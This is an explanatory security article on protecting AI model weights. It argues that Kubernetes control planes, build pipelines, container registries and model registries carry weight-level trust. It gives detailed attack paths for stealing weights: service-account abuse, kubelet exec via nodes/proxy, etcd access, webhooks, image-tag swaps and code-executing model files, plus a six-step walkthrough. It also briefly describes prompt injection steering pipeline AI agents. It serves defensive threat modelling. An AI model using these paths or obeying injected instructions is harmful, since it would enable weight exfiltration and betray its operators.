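# Why orchestration and deployment systems carry the same trust as AI model weights

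## What decides which software runs beside model weights

An AI model's weights are the numerical parameters that training sets. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, estimates that the largest models of 2025 had hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the company that trained it, so developers restrict who can read them. Other programs never read the weights but determine what else runs on the machines that hold them. These programs compile code, store it, ship it to data centres and select the machine that will run it. An attacker who controls them may be able to get the weights without having permission to read them.

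### Why the weights have to be readable somewhere

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the expense of training it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief with the weights needs only two more things. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The other is the model's architecture, the arrangement of its mathematical operations, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights. The prices are from 2024, but the argument depends on the enormous gap between them. The thief's copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or usage limits, and nobody can recall it. RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in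 which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. RAND sorts defences into five security levels, from SL1, which can probably stop amateurs, to SL5, which could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states. In 2024, RAND judged that no organisation could yet build an SL5 system.

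Encryption protects the weights on a disk or a network cable, but not while they are in use. Inference, the running of a trained model to get an answer, is a long series of operations such as matrix multiplication on the parameter values, so the hardware must have those values unencrypted. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider it too immature for inference at the scale and speed that AI services require. *C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, 2026), a design for protecting sensitive work on shared computer clusters, notes that model parameters stay in the graphics processor's memory for as long as the process runs. Because a commercial model has to be online almost all the time, its developer keeps decrypted copies on serving machines day and night. Each such machine is a weight-holding node, meaning a machine whose memory, disk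 or accelerators contain usable weights.

### One release, from code change to loaded model

Suppose an engineer fixes a fault in the inference server, the program that loads the weights and answers requests. The platform that stores the source code first decides whether to accept the fix, by applying the company's rule on how many colleagues must approve a change before it is added to the main version.

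The merge starts the deployment pipeline, the automated path from a source-code change to software running in production. A build server fetches the code and the outside libraries it uses, compiles them into a program, and packs the program with its supporting files into a container image, the package from which a machine can start it. The reviewers read only the source code, but the machines will run what the build server produced, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the two may differ if someone has tampered with the build environment.

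The pipeline then uploads the image to a container registry, the store from which production machines download their software. Every image has a digest, a hash of its contents that uniquely identifies it. Most also have a tag, a name such as "stable" that someone can later reassign to a different image. When a deployment request gives only the tag, the registry determines which image the machine downloads. A separate catalogue, the model registry, may record each model version, where its files are stored and which version to serve.

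Some companies add a check at this point. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, guidance for customers of its managed cluster service, recommends verifying the signatures on container images at deployment and signing the weights before they enter a registry. The signature check catches a swapped image, but it also adds two parties to the chain of trust, the holder of the signing key and the author of the policy on which signatures to accept.

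Now the release reaches the cluster, a group of machines under common management. Many companies manage theirs with Kubernetes, an open-source system that starts programs across machines, restarts them when they fail and moves them when a machine goes down. Its smallest unit is the pod, one or more containers placed together on one machine, or node. The services that decide what runs on which node form the control plane. Kubernetes' *Cluster Architecture* describes these main parts:

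- The API server is the front door of the control plane and takes in requests to start, change or stop pods.
- etcd is the database that stores all the cluster's data, including the descriptions of what should be running.
- The controllers compare those descriptions with what is actually running and create pods where some are missing.
- The scheduler picks a node for each new pod that does not yet have one.
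- The kubelet is an agent on every node that makes sure the containers of its pods are running.
- The container runtime is the software on the node that runs the containers.

To deploy the engineer's fix, the pipeline sends the API server a new description that specifies the image, the number of copies and the kind of accelerator. Admission control, a check at the API server, can accept, change or reject the request. If the request passes, the API server stores the description in etcd, the controllers create the pods, and the scheduler assigns them to nodes based on criteria such as hardware needs, policy constraints and closeness to data. On each chosen node, the kubelet has the container runtime download the image and start it. The new process reads which weights to load from its configuration or the model registry, fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key to decrypt it, and loads the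 weights into the accelerator's memory.

Only that last process needs to read the weights. The earlier systems in the chain handle code, names, addresses and descriptions, but any one of these systems could change which software runs as that process.

Some training clusters use Slurm, a job scheduler from scientific supercomputing, or Ray, a framework that spreads Python programs over many machines. Kubernetes also lets operators replace its default scheduler. The parts have different names in these setups, but some service still accepts jobs and starts them on nodes. With a managed service, the cloud provider runs the control plane, so part of the chain lies outside the AI developer's company.

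### Trust boundaries, and what belongs inside them

Security engineers call the parts of a system on which its safety rests the trusted computing base (TCB). The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software mechanisms that together enforce a security policy. The Shostack + Friends Blog, written by a specialist in threat modelling, describes it more plainly as the functionality on which everything else depends. "Trusted" here means that the owner has to rely on a component, whether or not it deserves that trust, so engineers try to keep the trusted computing base small.

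Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* treats a trust boundary, drawn as a line on a system diagram, as a logical construct that separates areas of a system with different levels of trust. For model weights, the useful boundary encloses every component whose misbehaviour could expose them.

Designers draw the trust boundary in very different places. Cohere's *Security Model*, an AI developer's account of a service that keeps customers' prompts private, puts it at the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated environment whose memory the host system cannot read. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a hardware-signed statement of which software was loaded in it. Asad and colleagues use the same hardware and exclude the Kubernetes control plane, the cloud provider's virtualisation software and operators with privileged access. Their boundary includes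 the chip makers, the code in the TEE, the service that checks attestations and the firm that physically houses the machines.

A component can still do harm when it is classified as outside the security boundary. A system is no more secure than whatever can change it, and this rule, which may be called the dependency principle, is a test for where the boundary can go.

Microsoft stated the idea earlier, for administrator accounts, as the "clean source principle". According to Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy*, the security of a system depends on every person, account or device that controls it. If an administrator logs in to a well-defended server from an infected laptop, the attacker on the laptop controls the session and, through it, the server, so the laptop needs the server's level of protection. An older Microsoft list of security "laws" contains two special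 cases of the principle: a computer is only as secure as its administrator is trustworthy, and an owner who runs an attacker's program loses control of the computer.

Weight encryption is a good example. Developers often keep the decryption key in a key management service, which releases it only to requesters that a written policy allows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that anyone who can edit this policy can technically decrypt the weights. Even someone who has never seen the key or opened the file can add themselves to the policy, and the service will then release the key to them.

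The principle has no natural stopping point. If the build server is a dependency of the weights, then so is the compiler on the build server, and so is the account of whoever installed the compiler. Microsoft acknowledges that large organisations have many thousands of these control relationships, some of them circular, and recommends untangling the most important first. It treats a rigorous review of every component in the supply chain as an optional extension, suited to organisations that face highly sophisticated attackers but lower in priority than its other controls. An AI developer aiming for SL4 or SL5 faces such attackers, so it would struggle to justify skipping the review.

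Infrastructure components also differ in how much control they have over a node. The scheduler chooses where a pod goes but does not write the pod's description. A service that can only read the cluster's performance figures changes nothing on any node. The protection a component needs therefore depends on what it could change on a node that holds weights, and not every component needs as much protection as the weights.

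### Reading, running and choosing

Three powers over model weights are easy to confuse, and much of the disagreement about how to protect the weights comes from that confusion.

The most obvious power is the ability to read the weights, either by opening the decrypted file or by reading the memory that holds it. Few components need this power. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a design in which only the inference server, not the server that processes customers' requests, receives the weights. A company listing who has access to its weights will probably start with this power and may not consider others.

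The next power is the ability to run code where the weights are readable. An engineer with a debugging shell on a node that holds weights has it, and a monitoring agent with high privileges on that node may have it too. Containers are isolated from one another, so whether a program on the node can reach the weights depends largely on the rights it runs with. But the operating system alone offers little protection against somebody who administers the node, and hardware encryption of memory does not fully solve this problem. Google Cloud cautions that its confidential nodes, which encrypt memory during use, do not protect against authorised users with node-level access, and it advises customers to strictly restrict shell access, remote logins and node-level debugging.

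The systems along the release path choose what code runs beside the model weights. They need no login on the node and no permission to read the weights, but control over the code can provide both kinds of access, because whoever chooses the code can choose a program that reads the weights. Someone who can read the weights on one machine gains no control over next week's release. A bad release can also reach every node that serves the model, through the same channel as a good one and looking just like it. A component has weight-level trust when compromising it is enough to obtain the weights, whether or not the component ever reads them. The control plane of an ordinary cluster appears to be a clear example.

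That conclusion holds only if the nodes run everything the control plane sends them, and nodes can be built to reject software. In the design of Asad and colleagues, a checker on each node compares the digest of every container image with a signed list and rejects any image that is not on it, even if the control plane requested it. In work it called early research, Anthropic describes a small trusted loader that accepts only programs signed by its continuous integration server. This server automatically builds and tests new code, and it signs a program only after several engineers have reviewed it.

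Both designs move the choice from the cluster to either the signer of the list or the build system and its reviewers. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes a similar limit to its own technology. Confidential computing should keep people with privileged access to the host, storage or network from seeing model weights. It does not protect against a malicious system image supplied by the model provider, or against a compromised administrator of attestation or key release.

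Some people accept that, because of how clusters work, anyone who can choose the software that runs beside the weights can also read them. They would guard schedulers, pipelines and registries as strictly as the weights. Others would build nodes that refuse unapproved software, so that controlling the cluster no longer means controlling the code. A third group expects either defence to fail at some point and concentrates on limiting how much data can leave. The first two groups disagree about whether the power to choose the code can be taken away from the systems that now hold it and, if it can, who would hold it afterwards.

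## How control of a Kubernetes cluster gives access to weights

An ordinary Kubernetes node runs whatever pods the API server assigns to it. The API server applies the company's software rules when it admits a pod. The kubelet, the agent on the node, has no list of acceptable programs of its own unless the operator has added one.

Kubernetes' restrictions on what passes between nodes and the API server mostly protect the cluster from its nodes. According to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, a kubelet may read only the pods assigned to its own node and the storage claims, settings and Secrets that those pods use. Secrets are objects that hold credentials such as passwords and keys. An attacker who takes over one node therefore cannot read every credential in the cluster. An optional plugin, NodeRestriction, also stops a kubelet from changing the records of other nodes. These rules do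 not let a node refuse an instruction from the API server.

The kubelet also has its own API, which the API server uses to reach running containers. Kubernetes' *Kubelet authentication/authorization* explains that the API server needs full rights to this API, including the right to run commands in any container on the node. By default, the kubelet accepts anonymous requests and authorises all of them, although Kubernetes notes that most providers tighten this. In the stricter configuration, the kubelet checks each caller's permissions with the API server, so an attacker who has taken over the API server can approve their own commands.

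### Creating a pod that can read the weights

Kubernetes usually limits what users can do through role-based access control (RBAC), a set of rules for which accounts may perform which actions on which kinds of objects. Many rules apply only within a single namespace, a named division of the cluster. Programs use service accounts. Each pod runs under one and proves that identity with a token, a signed credential normally kept among the pod's files.

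Permission to create pods implicitly grants other permissions. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that anyone who can create pods in a namespace can mount the Secrets, settings and storage volumes there, and can run the pod under any of the namespace's service accounts. Permission to create deployments and other objects that manage pods gives the same access. The API server checks whether the user may create the pod, but not whether the user may read everything the pod will read. A user who isn't allowed to read a Secret directly can therefore create a pod that reads the Secret and prints it.

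How control of a cluster exposes the weights depends on where the company stores them. Some clusters keep them on a persistent volume, which is storage that pods attach by naming a claim to it. Google Cloud describes this setup for its fast-loading disks, where the operator loads the data onto a new volume and redeploys the pods with a claim that refers to it. Any other pod in the namespace can name the same claim.

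Other clusters keep the weights in cloud storage. Google Cloud recommends Workload Identity Federation, which lets inference pods fetch the weights without a long-lived key. This is an improvement because there is no long-lived key for an attacker to copy. But the pod's service account now has permission to read the weights, so anyone who can create a pod in the account's namespace can run it under that account and read them too.

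An attacker can also get a service account token without creating a pod. Anyone with permission to create "serviceaccounts/token" objects in Kubernetes can issue tokens for existing service accounts. If the storage service accepts such a token, its holder can fetch the weights as the inference server. Kubernetes advises operators to turn off automatic mounting of tokens, which keeps them out of pods that don't need them. This does little against an attacker who writes the pod's description, because they can turn mounting back on there.

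Many companies give their engineers one of Kubernetes' built-in roles instead of writing their own rules. In an earlier release of *func ClusterRoles()*, the source code that defines these roles, the "edit" role allows its holder to create pods and deployments, run commands in containers, read and change Secrets, issue service account tokens and impersonate service accounts. A comment in the code describes the role as access to all user-level actions in a namespace. In the namespace that serves the model, those actions include several independent ways to get the weights. The built-in "view" role is much safer because it excludes access to Secrets and cannot start anything.

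### Entering a pod that already has them

An attacker who has permission to edit the deployment can also add a second container to the inference server's pod. The controllers then replace the running pods with new ones that hold both containers. Containers in a pod share its network and storage, as Asad and colleagues describe, and run under the same service account. The second container can therefore mount the volume that holds the weights or use the shared identity to fetch them. The inference server continues to answer requests, so its users may not notice.

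An even simpler method is to run a command in the live container. The API server passes the command to the kubelet on port 10250, which Datadog Security Labs' *kubernetes security fundamentals part 2* lists among the services open on every worker node. The command can access the container's files and runs under its identity. The attacker supplies no new image, so checking image signatures at admission does not prevent this.

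The Kubernetes permission "nodes/proxy" covers most of the kubelet's API, and the Kubernetes documentation warns that even the "get" form of it authorises running commands in any container on the node. This is because a program can open a two-way WebSocket connection with an ordinary HTTP GET request, and the kubelet treats that request as a "get" even when the connection will carry commands. An administrator might give this form of the permission to a monitoring service, believing that "get" means read-only. Requests made directly to the kubelet also skip admission control and are not recorded in the Kubernetes audit log.

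Kubernetes strengthened its warnings about this in January 2026. Since version 1.33, it has also enabled narrower permissions by default, so a monitoring tool can read a node's pod list or health status without the broader permission. Operators still have to remove the broader permission from their existing tools.

### Taking over the node

Containers normally see only their own files and processes. A privileged container has far fewer restrictions, and the Kubernetes documentation warns that anyone who can run one can use it to gain access to the node. A hostPath volume can also expose the node, because it attaches part of the node's file system to a pod. With unrestricted access to that file system, a container can read other containers' data and misuse the credentials of system services such as the kubelet. It may also reach the container runtime's socket, the local connection through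 which the kubelet starts containers, and use it to start more containers.

Namespaces do not stop this, because an attacker's pod can be in a namespace unrelated to the model as long as it runs on a node that holds the weights. The attacker can request such a node by specifying one of its labels, such as one that marks machines with accelerators.

The usual defence is a Pod Security Standard, a set of rules the API server uses to reject pods that request dangerous privileges. Kubernetes recommends its Baseline or Restricted standard wherever operators do not fully trust the people who create pods. However, labels on the namespace determine how strict the rules are, so a user with permission to modify the namespace may be able to relabel it and then submit a privileged pod.

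If an attacker reaches the node and steals the kubelet's credential, node authorisation limits them to the Secrets and volumes of the pods on that machine. This protects most of the cluster well, but on a node that holds weights, those pods include the inference server, so the attacker can still reach its Secrets and volumes.

A kubelet can also start pods without the API server, using descriptions of these "static pods" that it reads from a directory on the node or from a web address. According to the Kubernetes project, a static pod runs even if it fails admission control, and one with an invalid namespace name does not appear in the Kubernetes API. Static pods cannot mount the cluster's Secrets, but they can mount the node's file system. Any tool that writes configuration files to the nodes holding the weights may therefore be able to start software there, even if it has no Kubernetes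 account.

### Changing the cluster's records

Someone who writes a pod's description directly into etcd, the cluster's database, bypasses the API server's checks, and the rest of the cluster treats the pod like any other. Kubernetes (2018) described write access to etcd as equivalent to root (unlimited administrator rights) on the entire cluster. Its current guide to Kubernetes databases still equates access to etcd with root permission and says that ideally only the API server should have it.

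Access to etcd is also hard to restrict to part of its data. In most clusters, clients authenticate to etcd with certificates, and etcd treats all accepted clients alike. The Kubernetes project warns that even a certificate meant only for health checks can typically give full read and write access.

An attacker who can read etcd, the cluster's database, can often get the weights, because etcd stores the cluster's Secrets, and a Secret may contain a credential for the weight storage or an administrator's account. Backups carry the same risk, because a snapshot file contains the cluster's entire state. The Kubernetes documentation advises operators to encrypt these files. If they haven't, anyone who can read the backup storage can search it for credentials without connecting to the cluster.

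A mutating admission webhook is a separate program that receives incoming objects from the API server and can change them before they are stored in the cluster's database. Companies use these webhooks for tasks such as adding a logging container to every pod. Someone who controls the webhook, or who can edit the configuration that determines which webhook the API server calls, can add a container to every new serving pod or replace its image. The cluster will then run something different from the deployment an engineer submitted, even if colleagues reviewed every line of it. A validating webhook can only accept or reject objects, but its operator can read every object sent to it.

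Some permissions let users gain others. The "bind" permission lets users assign roles that contain rights they do not have. "Impersonate" lets them act as another account, and the power to approve certain certificate requests can give them a certificate in the name of a system component. Members of the built-in system:masters group bypass RBAC, so an administrator cannot revoke their access by deleting their roles. A list of everyone who may create pods in the serving namespace would omit all these people.

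### Which components can get the weights on their own

The grades in the table assume an ordinary cluster, where nodes accept any image and the serving account can read the weights. A "yes" means that the component, with its usual permissions, carries the same trust as the weights.

| Component or account | What it may write | What that yields | Enough alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API server | Any object, and commands to every kubelet | New or altered pods; commands in live containers | Yes |
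| etcd, write access | Any stored object, without admission control | New pods and changed access rules | Yes |
| etcd, read access or an unencrypted snapshot | Nothing | The cluster's stored Secrets | Often; it depends on what the Secrets open |
| Controller manager | Secrets, service accounts and tokens | The identity of the inference server | Yes |
| Mutating webhook | The objects that the API server sends to it | An added container or a different image | Yes, if it receives serving pods |
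| Validating webhook | Nothing; it accepts or rejects | A view of the objects it checks | No, unless they include a useful Secret |
| Scheduler | Pod placement and status; it may delete pods | Choice of node; forced restarts | No |
| Kubelet on a weight-holding node | Containers on that node | The weights on that node | Yes |
| Kubelet on another node | Containers on that node | Credentials of the pods there | No, unless a pod there has strong permissions |
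| Monitoring service with nodes/proxy | Commands in containers | Whatever the inference server can read | Yes |
| Monitoring service with metrics access only | Nothing | Performance figures | No |
| Account with the "edit" role in the serving namespace | Pods, deployments, Secrets and tokens | The serving identity and its volumes | Yes |

The controller manager runs Kubernetes' standard controllers. KodeKloud's *Securing Controller Manager Scheduler*, a set of training notes, describes its work as keeping the right number of pod copies running and managing service accounts. The controller manager's default role also lets it read and change Secrets throughout the cluster and issue tokens for service accounts. An attacker who controls it can issue a token for the inference server's account and use that token to request the weights directly.

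Asad and colleagues count a Kubernetes administrator with credentials among the insiders who can read data from memory or take model weights from storage. Their company sells a product meant to prevent this, which gives it a commercial interest in the claim, but the Kubernetes project's warnings support what they say.

### The scheduler

The scheduler is the hardest case for the view that the whole control plane needs the same trust as the weights. Its default role in *func ClusterRoles()* lets it assign pods to nodes, delete pods and update their status, but not create pods, change a pod's image or read Secrets. An attacker with only these permissions could disrupt the service but would have no obvious way to start a program that copies the weights.

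Kubernetes' *Hardening Guide* warns that a misconfigured scheduler can target particular nodes and evict the workloads on them, and that a faulty plugin can stop new pods from being scheduled. These are threats to availability, and the guide does not describe a way to read data through the scheduler.

An attacker who controls both the scheduler and a node, even an unimportant one, can combine their permissions to gain access to sensitive pods. Through the scheduler, the attacker deletes a serving pod, waits for the controllers to create a replacement, and assigns the replacement to the compromised node. Node authorisation then lets that node's kubelet read the pod's Secrets and storage claims, because the pod is now assigned to it. This rule is meant to contain a compromised node, but it depends on the scheduler to keep sensitive pods off that node. The scheduler therefore needs much stronger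 protection than a metrics collector, although compromising it alone is not enough for this attack.

Some details of the setup could change the scheduler's grade. Kubernetes has a separate built-in role for volume scheduling that allows updates to persistent volumes and the claims on them, so a scheduler with this role has some influence over which storage a pod receives. A company that writes its own scheduler may have given it wider rights than the standard one. If the scheduler runs on the same host as the API server, an attacker who breaks out of the scheduler's process may find the API server's key to etcd on the disk. Many operators would then do better to protect the whole host at the level of its most powerful component than to rely on the scheduler's limited permissions.

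Some parts of the control plane don't have permissions that would let them get the weights on their own, and several components outside it do have that access. These include a monitoring service with nodes/proxy permission and a backup store full of unencrypted snapshots. A company that secured only its control plane would leave both open.

### From "create deployments" to readable weights

In this example, an attacker has stolen the credential for an account called release-bot, which can only create deployments in the namespace "serving". The account cannot read Secrets, create pods directly, run commands in containers or log in to nodes, and it has no access to the cloud storage that holds the weights as an encrypted file. The inference server runs under a service account called model-server, which can read the file and get the decryption key from a key management service.

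1. The attacker submits a new deployment. Its description specifies a program of the attacker's choice and asks for it to run as model-server. Release-bot has no permission to look up the name of that account, but such names usually appear in configuration files that many engineers can read.
2. The API server checks whether release-bot may create deployments in "serving". It may, so the request passes. RBAC requires no separate permission to use model-server, because the right to create workloads already includes it.
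3. The controllers see a deployment without pods and create one, using their own permissions. Release-bot's lack of permission to create pods makes no difference.
4. The scheduler assigns the pod to a node with room for it. An accelerator is unnecessary, since copying a file requires no matrix multiplication.
5. The kubelet on that node may now read whatever the pod's description refers to. It starts the attacker's program with the identity of model-server.
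6. The program fetches the encrypted file, obtains the key under the same identity, and decrypts the weights.

A node that had nothing to do with the model now holds its weights. The attacker can read them even though release-bot never had permission to, but still has to get a very large file out of the company's network.

Several sensible precautions do not stop this attack. The attacker's program needs no special privileges, so it can comply with the Restricted security standard. Short-lived credentials do not help because the cluster issues a fresh one to the new pod. Encrypting the file only adds a request to the key management service, which checks the account but does not check which program is using it.

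The company can block this attack by moving the model-server service account to a namespace where release-bot cannot create anything. A pod can run only under a service account from its own namespace, so the attacker's deployment in "serving" would refer to an account that no longer exists there, and the controllers could not create the pod. If the weights were on a persistent volume, the company would have to move the persistent volume claim as well. This change follows Kubernetes' advice to separate resources of different trust levels by namespace and to treat boundaries inside a namespace as weak. It does not prevent an attack through a privileged pod, so "serving" would still need an enforced security standard.

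Moving the account is easy if release-bot deploys only supporting services, such as the server that receives customers' requests. If it deploys the inference server, some account must be able to create workloads in the new namespace, and a thief with that account's credential could follow the same six steps. The company would then need to check the software, either at admission or on the node. In many companies, the account that can create these workloads belongs to the deployment pipeline, which uses it many times a day without a person watching.

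## How build pipelines, container registries and model registries give the same access

A deployment pipeline holds other credentials besides its cluster account. In a 2026 threat model of the path from a developer's laptop to a Kubernetes pod, CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, warns that the systems that build and test code hold some of a company's most powerful credentials. It lists source-control tokens, registry logins, cloud keys and signing keys. Container and model registries usually hold fewer credentials. Much of their power comes from determining which file a name refers to, because anyone who can change that can change what a node loads.

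### What an attacker can do with the pipeline

An attacker who controls the pipeline can use its existing credentials to build a program, sign it, publish it to the container registry and tell the cluster to run it. An admission rule that rejects unsigned images can stop this only if the compromised pipeline job cannot use the signing key. CNCF recommends such a rule and says it will work whatever a compromised job tries to push, but also lists signing keys among the things these systems hold.

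The attacker may not need those credentials, because a changed build step can add code to the inference server after reviewers have approved the source. The pipeline then signs and releases the result as usual. Signed provenance records, which list an image's source and build steps, can help expose such a change.

Attackers can also reach the weights through outside libraries, because library code runs inside the process that has the weights in memory. An attacker who adds malicious code to one of these libraries doesn't need an account at the AI company, but does have to wait until the company builds with the altered version. That could take months if the company pins its libraries to exact versions.

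Some companies also connect AI agents to their pipelines, for example to read build logs and repair failed builds. CNCF points out that these agents read text from outsiders, such as a library's release notes, and that instructions hidden in the text can change what an agent does. An attacker who writes such text could then steer a program that holds production credentials. CNCF advises companies to give such jobs short-lived, narrow credentials and to have a person approve changes to production.

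GitOps reduces the pipeline's power by giving it no account on the cluster. Instead, a controller inside the cluster, such as Argo CD or Flux, reads deployment descriptions from a source-code repository and applies only merged ones. A person approves each merge, so a stolen pipeline credential cannot start an arbitrary pod unless it can also approve merges. But the pipeline still builds the images, and the approver cannot tell what an image contains from its version number or digest. The controller also needs permission to create workloads, so it carries the same trust as the model weights.

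Training clusters have the same problem, often with fewer checks. Hawkins describes one case in *Becoming the trainer*, a 2025 study from X-Force Red, the IBM team that tests clients' systems by attacking them. An attacker finds a token for a company's source-code service on a shared drive and uses it to edit a project file in a training repository. An automated job fetches the new version and runs it on a machine in SageMaker, Amazon's machine-learning service. This gives the attacker a command shell on that machine, which the token alone could not access. Hawkins notes that the settings on such machines often include credentials for model registries and data stores. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the repository would probably have blocked this attack.

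### Tags, digests and the container registry

A container registry can't start anything, so an attacker who controls one has to wait for a node to request an image. How the deployment refers to that image determines whether the attacker can substitute a different one.

Suppose a deployment specifies the image "inference:v4.2", where "v4.2" is a tag, and 40 nodes have already downloaded it. An attacker with write access to the registry uploads another image and moves the tag to it. The running pods do not change. When a pod restarts, the pull policy determines whether the node contacts the registry. According to Kubernetes' *Images*, the default for a tag like this one is to download the image only if the node has no local copy. A pod that restarts on one of the 40 nodes therefore gets the original image. If a pod starts on a new node, that node downloads the attacker's image and runs it under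 the inference server's service account, which can fetch the weights.

The swap spreads faster if the deployment uses the tag "latest" or no tag at all. Kubernetes then checks the registry by default every time a container starts, so any restart can bring in the replacement. Operators can also force this check for all pods with the AlwaysPullImages admission controller. The Kubernetes project recommends it for clusters shared by several customers, because otherwise one customer's pod might use another's private image from the node's cache. On a cluster that uses tags, this privacy measure also helps a swapped image reach more nodes. In version 1.35, Kubernetes by default checks a pod's credentials before it uses most cached private images, which provides some of the same protection without a fresh download each time.

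If the deployment had specified the image's digest, all 41 nodes would have run the original, because no other image has the same digest. The attacker could still have deleted the image and stopped new pods from starting, but could not have replaced it. When a description contains both a tag and a digest, Kubernetes uses only the digest to download the image.

Some companies let engineers write tags and use an admission controller to convert each tag to a digest when the cluster creates the pod. This keeps every copy of the program the same, but does not help if the attacker moved the tag before the conversion, because the controller then pins the attacker's image. It is safer for the pipeline to record the digest when it builds the image and put that digest in the deployment.

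Read access to a container registry is much less dangerous, since it gives an attacker the inference program but normally not the weights. But if a company packs the weights into the image, anyone who can download the image also gets the weights. Kubernetes advises operators to keep sensitive data out of images for this reason.

### Base images and package caches

A digest guarantees that a node runs the image that the build produced, but the build may have used inputs that were tampered with. Most builds start from a base image, a package of operating system files and common tools prepared by someone else. If the build instructions refer to the base image by tag, an attacker can point the tag to a malicious one. The build server then produces a compromised image with a valid digest, and the deployment pins that digest.

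Many companies also keep an internal cache of outside packages so that their builds don't depend on public websites. Someone who can write to the cache can replace a library in every later build without changing the public original. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) includes the same attack in its threat model, though for code distributed with AI models shared online rather than for software packages. An attacker alters files in a mirror, a proxy or a local cache, and later loads run the altered code without any further network traffic. Inspecting the original repository would not reveal the change.

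The remedy is also similar to the one for images. A build can keep a list of expected package hashes and stop if a download does not match. The cache then cannot substitute files unnoticed, as long as the hashes did not come from the cache. Without such a list, the package cache belongs inside the trust boundary, even though its team may see it as a way to speed up builds.

Operators can also cache container images on nodes in advance, and under the default pull policy Kubernetes will use a cached image that matches the tag. The tool that prepares the nodes' disks can therefore supply the program that runs beside the weights without using the container registry.

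### What a model registry can do

Model registries differ widely in the access they give. The simplest kind is only a catalogue, and a separate storage service checks who may open the files. MLflow, a widely used open-source tool for recording training runs and models, can work this way. MLflow's *Artifact Stores* describes a database for the records and a separate store for large files such as weights. If users open the store with their own credentials, someone who steals only a catalogue login learns where the weights are but cannot download them.

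MLflow can also run as a proxy that holds the storage credentials and fetches files for its users. The documentation warns that everyone with access to the server then has access to the files it serves. Every request reaches the storage service under the server's identity, so the service's own rules can't distinguish between users. Routing all access through one place does make it easier to secure and audit, as the documentation says, but it also means the server must be trusted as much as the weights themselves.

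The server's own permissions may be broader than its job requires. Instructions from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, for a managed MLflow server include an example role that can read, write and list files in every storage location. A company that copied the example unchanged could give the server access to weights that its engineers had never registered there.

Newer versions of MLflow can also issue presigned URLs, which let anyone who has one download a file directly from storage. Each URL expires after 300 seconds by default. This limits the damage if one leaks, but an attacker with a working login can request another.

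An attacker who can edit the catalogue could change the record so that the inference server loads another file, if the server can read the new location. If that file contains only numbers, the company serves the wrong model, which is sabotage but does not reveal the weights. To steal the weights this way, the attacker needs a file that can run code or exploit the program that loads it.

Some registries can also start a deployment. According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, marking a model version as approved in SageMaker can trigger its deployment. AWS's *Update deployment information (Studio)* adds that an event rule must be in place, as it is for models built from SageMaker's project templates. With those templates, according to AWS, changing a version from approved to rejected deploys the latest version that is still approved. Someone who can only reject models can therefore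 push production back to an older version, perhaps one with a known weakness.

Changes to a registry can reach a running server if the server polls the registry for updates. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations*, a guide to its Triton inference server, warns that dynamic updates to the model repository can lead to arbitrary code execution. Triton disables these updates by default. If an operator turns on directory polling, the server loads changes to the repository automatically. Anyone who can write to the repository may then be able to run code on the server that holds the weights, without a new release, a new pod or a Kubernetes account.

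### Model files that run code

Loading a model can run code if the file uses a format such as Python's pickle. Pickle saves an object as a small program that rebuilds it when someone loads the file, and an attacker can add other instructions to that program. Until recently, PyTorch, one of the main AI software libraries, relied heavily on pickle for its model files.

Tensor-only formats store a model without an attached program. A safetensors file, for example, holds only tensors, which are arrays of numbers, and descriptive text called metadata. PyTorch's own loader now also accepts only weights by default. With either defence, an attacker who replaces a model file can still change the numbers but can no longer simply attach a program.

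Some risk remains in the software that reads the files. In January 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported on three AI libraries from NVIDIA, Salesforce and Apple. All three passed a model's metadata to a configuration tool that would call any function the metadata specified, so a malicious file could run code. Two of the libraries worked only with safetensors. The developers fixed the flaws, and as of December 2025 Unit 42 had found no attacks that used them. But it counted over a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and almost 50 of them used the same tool in some way. *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise* (Cherny, 2026) describes a way around the weights-only setting, PyTorch's stricter loader.

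Other models come with code on purpose, because a new architecture may have parts that a configuration file cannot describe. Its developers then distribute Python files that the loading software needs to use the weights. When users enable a setting such as "trust_remote_code", these files run with the same privileges as any other local Python program. Siddiq and colleagues analysed about 45,000 repositories containing such code across five model-sharing platforms. If a company's registry supplies these files along with the weights, write access to the registry amounts to write access to the inference server.

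Pickle files are still common. *PickleBall* (2025), which tracked Hugging Face up to March 2025, found that models available only as pickle were downloaded over 400 million times a month. Repositories with both pickle and safetensors versions had another 1.7 billion downloads, and developers often keep the old pickle file after converting a model. These figures cover public models, so they are weak evidence of how the largest AI developers store their own weights. Those developers control both the format and the loading software, and could ban pickle from their serving machines.

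An attacker who can overwrite a company's main model file can often read it too, and then doesn't need to make it run code to get the weights. File formats that can run code are more dangerous when a less protected model is loaded on the same node, such as a small classifier that screens users' requests. The company may let many people update the classifier, and if its file can run code with enough privileges, any of them can reach the main model's weights.

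### Stolen logins on machine-learning platforms

In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's X-Force team showed what attackers can take from machine learning operations (MLOps) platforms without finding a software flaw. Companies use these platforms to develop, train and deploy models. The researchers assumed that the attacker already had valid credentials, for instance from a shared drive, an employee's computer or a phishing message.

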